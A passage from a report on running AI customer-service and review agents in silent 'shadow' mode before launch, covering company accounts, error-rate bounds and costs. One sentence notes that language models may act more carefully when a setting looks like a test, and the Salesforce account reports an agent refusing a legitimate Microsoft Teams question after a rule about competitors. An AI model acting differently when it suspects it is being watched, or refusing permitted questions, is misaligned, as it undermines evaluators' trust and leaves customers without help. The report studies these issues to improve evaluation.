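After launch, an agent's mistakes can also stay in the records and affect later cases. Suppose the agent wrongly notes that a customer damaged her own lamp. In shadow, the software discards the note after the run, and the next case starts from records that only workers have changed. After launch, the note stays, and both the agent and the workers may rely on it when she returns something else. If the agent made such an error in 1% of 10,000 monthly requests, it would add 100 false notes a month.

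Hospitals have the same problem. Joshi and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee an unchanged model will keep improving outcomes, because patient populations change and deploying a model has effects of its own. They recommend continued monitoring after launch, even for a model that has passed a silent trial.

Language models may also behave differently when a setting looks like a test, so an agent that recognises that tool replies are invented may be more careful in shadow than with real customers.

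A canary release would reveal some of these effects, such as false notes, but could miss others. If the agent handles only one request in ten, fraudsters have less reason to study it, and workers still get plenty of ordinary cases.

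## What companies report, and what a shadow period costs

Before paying for a shadow month, the retailer would want to know how well other companies' shadow results predicted what happened after launch. Too little was published from 2024 to 2026 to answer that. For an agent that ran silently beside staff and then went live, no published account seems to include all of the trial's length, the number of cases, the agreement rate and the later results. Companies that describe such trials give few figures, and most papers with good figures describe something else, such as a live experiment or a test on stored cases.

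### Finance, claims and security

The clearest description comes from Hummingbird, which sells software for investigating financial crime. According to Chapin, in *Lowering the Risk of High-Stakes AI*, the company's agents can start in "observe mode". When an alert opens a review, the agent predicts what the investigator will decide, and the software hides the prediction from the investigator. Once the investigator has finished, the software compares the prediction with the decision. If they differ too much, Hummingbird changes the agent's instructions, model, tools or data. Later, the agent may show its recommendations to investigators and eventually complete some reviews alone, though some customers never go that far. Chapin doesn't say how long observe mode lasts, how many reviews it covers, or how often the agent and investigator agree.

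OnePay, a financial-services company, built a similar agent for money-laundering investigations, but an analyst still decides every case. In its account, the company gives no agreement rate either. It does report that when the agent misapplied a policy, the policy was almost always ambiguous, and that fixing the wording helped the analysts too.

Ramp sells an agent that reviews employees' expenses. According to Ramp's *Set Up Policy Agent*, the agent first evaluates a company's recent expenses, a form of replay, and then new ones as they come in. Companies with their own approval rules start with recommendations only, but automatic approval may already be on for new customers who keep the default settings. Ramp's *Policy Agent Overview* claims that early customers cut manual reviews by about 85% with accuracy above 99%. An agent that approved everything could match that accuracy if more than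 99% of expenses were within policy.

The software firm GetWidget says a fraud agent for a US bank took 11 weeks to reach shadow mode. It doesn't name the bank, so outsiders can't check its figures.

The public evidence on insurance claims comes from stored files. In *InsClaimBench* (2026), six language models and human evaluators judge the same claims, first against each rule, then on whether the claim is payable and for how much. The retailer could use the same breakdown to find where its agent goes wrong. But the models receive the complete file as text, so the test doesn't cover getting a missing document from a customer.

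Security has the same gap, and small test sets make it worse. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5, now an older model, correctly classified 97.1% of the alerts in a set of 35. Only five of the alerts were real attacks, and the model missed one of them. Dismissing every alert would have scored 86%. With so few attacks, the model's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 72%. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) explains that a miss is serious because a closed alert may get no further review, so the attack continues unseen.

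*Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (D'Antonio, 2026) comes closer to shadow running. An agent assessed support tickets as they arrived and later compared its assessments with how staff had resolved the tickets. It then suggested changes to the runbook, the written procedure that staff follow. This is a good use of disagreements, but the agent was judging its own assessments. In *Owner-Harm* (2026), a safety checker ran in shadow before taking over, but it ran beside a rule-based system instead of staff, and the checker's developer reviewed the disagreements.

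### Customer service after launch

Two papers on customer-service agents report live results, though neither set of figures comes from a silent shadow. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes an agent that suggested actions to staff, who accepted or corrected them. A second model learned from their responses when to trust the agent. The agent now acts alone when its confidence score is above a threshold and otherwise hands the step to a worker. In an A/B test with about 15,000 customers in each group, staff's active time fell by 39%, and the paper reports no loss of quality. Some staff may have accepted suggestions out of habit, but the A/B test directly measured the time they spent.

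*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) follows an agent from a live trial into ordinary use. During the trial, experts looked for "consultation errors", such as a question or action unrelated to what the customer needed. They found at least one in 9.3% of the new agent's interactions, compared with 25.9% in the control group. In a separate review of 722 conversation segments, 0.7% contained a critical error, under the company's limit of 5%.

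In the five weeks after launch, the agent automated more of the work than in the trial, and customer satisfaction held steady. The company recorded no operational incidents, but reviewers found consultation errors in 1,644 of 13,615 conversations (12.1%), so a lack of incidents does not show that errors are rare. The error rate may not mean that the agent got worse, because the trial compared only 747 interactions and the later reviewers may have applied different standards.

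### How companies evaluate deployed agents

Pan and colleagues suggest that companies share little partly because most agents in use are proprietary. They surveyed people working on 86 deployed agents and interviewed 20 teams, 14 with agents in full use and six running pilots. A company can't calculate an agreement rate without comparing its agent with staff. Only 39% of those surveyed compared their agent with a non-agentic alternative, such as existing software or staff, and 26% said no meaningful baseline existed.

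Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark (a set of tasks with expected answers). They relied on A/B tests, users' feedback and monitoring instead. Teams in fields without public data spent months collecting and labelling cases for a benchmark. Feedback can be slow too. The developers of one insurance agent learned of its mistakes only through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment.

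Many teams reduce the risk by limiting what the agent can do. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system, so it is much like a permanent visible shadow. About two-thirds of the surveyed agents take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. Teams also often release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less damage and experts are close by.

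Agents have improved since the survey, but the lack of baselines is a fault in the evaluation, and a better model doesn't fix it.

### A checker that stayed quiet for 26 days

The most careful published account of moving from shadow to live use is *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), which describes a program that checks an agent system's output. The program replaces no staff, but the decision to switch it on is similar to the decision to launch an agent. That system, made up of language-model agents, sometimes turned its own errors into convincing text, and once wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" based only on an error page. Wu built the checker to catch such output and ran it in shadow, logging its alarms without letting them affect quality scores or notify anyone.

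On its first run, the checker wrongly flagged the repeated star ratings in about ten content sources as filler text. The same false alarm would have recurred every day after launch. Wu fixed it that day, and the checker raised no alarms during the 26-day shadow period that followed.

Wu had set the conditions for switching the checker on before reading the shadow data:

1. No recurring false alarm remains unfixed.
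2. The checker has either caught at least one real fault or raised no alarms.
3. It costs almost nothing to run on quiet days.

Writing down the conditions made it harder for Wu to change them later. But Wu was both the builder and the only reviewer, and the second condition allows a launch without evidence that the checker can catch a fault in live use.

Preparing the switch exposed two more problems. The program that started the checker never read the setting that would turn it on, so the checker would have stayed in shadow while Wu believed it was live. Automated tests had also been writing fake failures into the checker's records for about two months. On the first live day, another mistake kept alarms from affecting the scores, although the reports were labelled as if they did. The retailer should therefore test the launch switch, for example with a test customer whose refund should go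 through once the agent is live.

The checker then ran live for 12 recorded days and again raised no alarms. Wu reports its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined rather than 100%, because it would be zero divided by zero.

On stored examples, the checker caught all six known kinds of false output but none of four new ones. A month in which it flags nothing may therefore mean that nothing went wrong, or that something went wrong that it couldn't recognise.

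### What a clean run proves

The refund agent could have a clean run too. Suppose judges check 2,000 of its shadow decisions and find no serious error, such as a refund sent to the wrong person. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*.

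For 2,000 clean cases, the bound is 0.15%, which still allows 150 serious errors in 100,000 requests.

| Cases checked without a serious error | Upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors that would allow in 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 2% | 200 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 15 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single serious error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, or 0.24% for 2,000 cases.

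The number *n* includes only cases that someone has checked for serious errors. If the agent handles 10,000 requests and judges read 800, *n* is 800. Bringing the bound down to one in 10,000 would require checking 30,000 requests, which would take 6,000 hours of work if two judges each spent six minutes on every request. For errors that rare, the retailer would do better to limit the damage, for instance by having a person approve every large refund.

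The rule also assumes that the cases are independent and resemble the ones the agent will handle later. If 1,500 of the 2,000 requests are routine gift returns, those 1,500 provide almost no evidence about how the agent handles recalled products. If engineers change the agent after every 200 cases, ten clean batches show only that each version passed 200 cases.

Wu's 26 quiet days illustrate both limits. If each day counts as one case, false alarms could still occur on as many as about one day in nine. But the checker read output from much the same jobs every day, so the days weren't really independent. The bound also doesn't cover faults the checker missed.

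Small firms will rarely have enough cases to show that an agent's rate of serious errors is low. The 90-day plan by Koch and Wellbrock allows only 25 days for the prototype and the shadow run together. If a firm runs the agent in shadow for 15 days at 20 cases a day, it will have 300 cases. Even if none of them contains a serious error, up to 1% of the agent's decisions could.

### What the refund desk would pay

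The cost of a shadow period has four parts:

cost = model use + engineering + judging + savings delayed

The refund desk's figures below use assumed prices and wages. Workers cost $30 an hour, judges $40 and engineers $100, including employers' costs. The agent costs 12 cents a request, as before.

If two engineers spend four weeks building the parts that only the shadow run requires, such as the overlay, the imitated payment tool and the program that pairs decisions, they work 320 hours. If two judges each spend six minutes on each of 800 requests, judging takes 160 hours in total, plus a few more for a third judge where the two differ.

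The delayed savings depend on what the agent would do after launch. Suppose it would handle the 7,000 simple requests, which take workers 700 hours a month, and staff would spend 100 hours a month checking and repairing its work. The retailer would save 600 hours, worth $18,000, and pay $840 for the model, so each month of delay costs $17,160. If the engineers build the shadow environment while others are still developing the agent, the delay is about six weeks, which covers a month of shadow running and two weeks to judge the results.

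| Part | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model use | 10,000 requests × $0.12 | $1,200 |
| Engineering | 320 hours × $100 | $32,000 |
| Judging | 160 hours × $40 | $6,400 |
| Savings delayed | 1.5 months × $17,160 | $25,740 |
| Total | | $65,340 |

The shadow month would therefore cost nearly as much as four months of savings. AWS describes the cost of shadow testing as the infrastructure for running two versions at once, but here model use is only 2% of the total. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed likewise considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the cost of experts' time.

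The delayed savings are the least certain part. If the agent isn't ready, launching it six weeks earlier would lose money instead of saving it. The 600 hours are worth $18,000 only if the retailer cuts paid hours or has other useful work for the staff.

The retailer can save money on engineering by stopping each run when the agent first tries to change a record. If that reduces the work to 80 hours, the total falls to $41,340, but the log will no longer show how the agent finishes a case.

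Request volume matters more than any of these choices. A shop with 500 similar requests a month would save about $858 a month by using the agent, so it would need more than three years to recover $32,000 of engineering costs. Even the cheaper version would take nine months to pay back. A shop that size needs a supplier that has already built the shadow environment, or another way to start.

### Shadow running, live release or simulation first

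Starting in shadow keeps an untested agent's mistakes from affecting anyone outside the company. This matters most when a mistake is hard to notice or undo, such as wrongly closing a security alert. A small live release would expose real cases to that mistake, and staff might not notice it. Shadow running also records how staff make decisions before the agent has influenced them.

However, the company pays for weeks of work before it learns anything about how customers respond. Other precautions take less work. GitHub's *Safe Rollout*, a guide to automated work on software projects, recommends starting with reports only, then showing people a preview of proposed changes. It reserves shadow evaluation for when a preview isn't enough and someone has to test the actual process of making changes.

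Supporters of a small live release can point to the business software company Salesforce. Its *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* describes how the company introduced an agent on its own help site in autumn 2024. In the first week, Salesforce offered the agent to only 10% of signed-in users. There were fewer than 150 conversations, and the team read them all. When customers mentioned a product called "live chat", the agent treated this as a request to talk to a person. It also recommended a competitor's product. After it was told not to discuss competitors, it refused to answer a question about connecting to Microsoft Teams.

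The team also learned that customers kept talking to the agent for eight or ten turns, much longer than expected, and seemed more willing to ask it questions they might find embarrassing. The team could not have learned this from a silent shadow. After a few weeks, the chief executive, Marc Benioff, told the team it was being too conservative. Ten months after the launch, the agent was handling 45,000 conversations a week and resolving about 85% of them, by the company's count.

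A live release can also be cheap. If the refund agent handled 1,000 requests and wrongly paid $80 on 3% of them, the retailer would lose $2,400, far less than the cost of a shadow month.

But 150 conversations is a small sample. Even if none had contained a serious error, the true rate could have been 2%, or 900 serious errors a week at the later volume of 45,000 conversations. Reading that many at two minutes each would take 1,500 hours a week, so nobody could have checked them all. A shadow run might also have caught the confusion over "live chat" and the competitor's product before any customer saw them. Salesforce's agent mainly gave instructions, though the company planned to let it make changes on customers' behalf later. A wrong instruction does less harm than a wrong payment, especially when the customer can ask for a person at any time.

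The resolution rate can also be misleading. *Why not just ship it*, by Fin, which sells AI customer-service agents, points out that a company can raise this rate by making it harder for customers to reach a person, which lowers their satisfaction. It recommends choosing the sample size and main measure before a live test, and running the test for whole weeks.

Engineers can repeat a simulation after every change and include dangerous cases that seldom occur. A simulation can also continue past the point where an agent and a worker would act differently. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) tested an agent that asks upset customers about their problem and directs them to the right help. Trying an early version on such customers would be hard to justify. In invented scenarios, the agent classified problems up to 30.6% more accurately than the older system. AWS's order of testing also puts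 shadow runs last, after tests of separate parts and complete tasks. Nubank used simulated customers to screen out weak versions before live tests.

The weakness of simulation is that a person or a model has to invent the customers. In the study of distressed customers, automatic scoring matched people's ratings 76% to 92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% of the time on qualities such as empathy and frustration, which matter most to someone in distress.

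The best start therefore depends on the work.

| | Shadow first | Small live release first | Simulation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Thousands of cases a month | Few enough for staff to read every case | Few real cases, or few of the dangerous kind |
| Reversibility | Mistakes are costly or impossible to undo | Staff can find and correct mistakes quickly | Mistakes would seriously harm someone |
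| Length of task | One or two decisions | Several turns that depend on customers' replies | Many steps, with little overlap with what staff do |

The refund desk handles many short cases and can't recall a card payment, so a silent month is a reasonable start. A few days of simulated requests should come first, so that the obvious faults can be found and fixed. If the same agent also answers questions about delivery times, the retailer could release that part to a few customers straight away. The shop with 500 requests could also start with simulated ones, then have a worker approve every refund the agent drafts.
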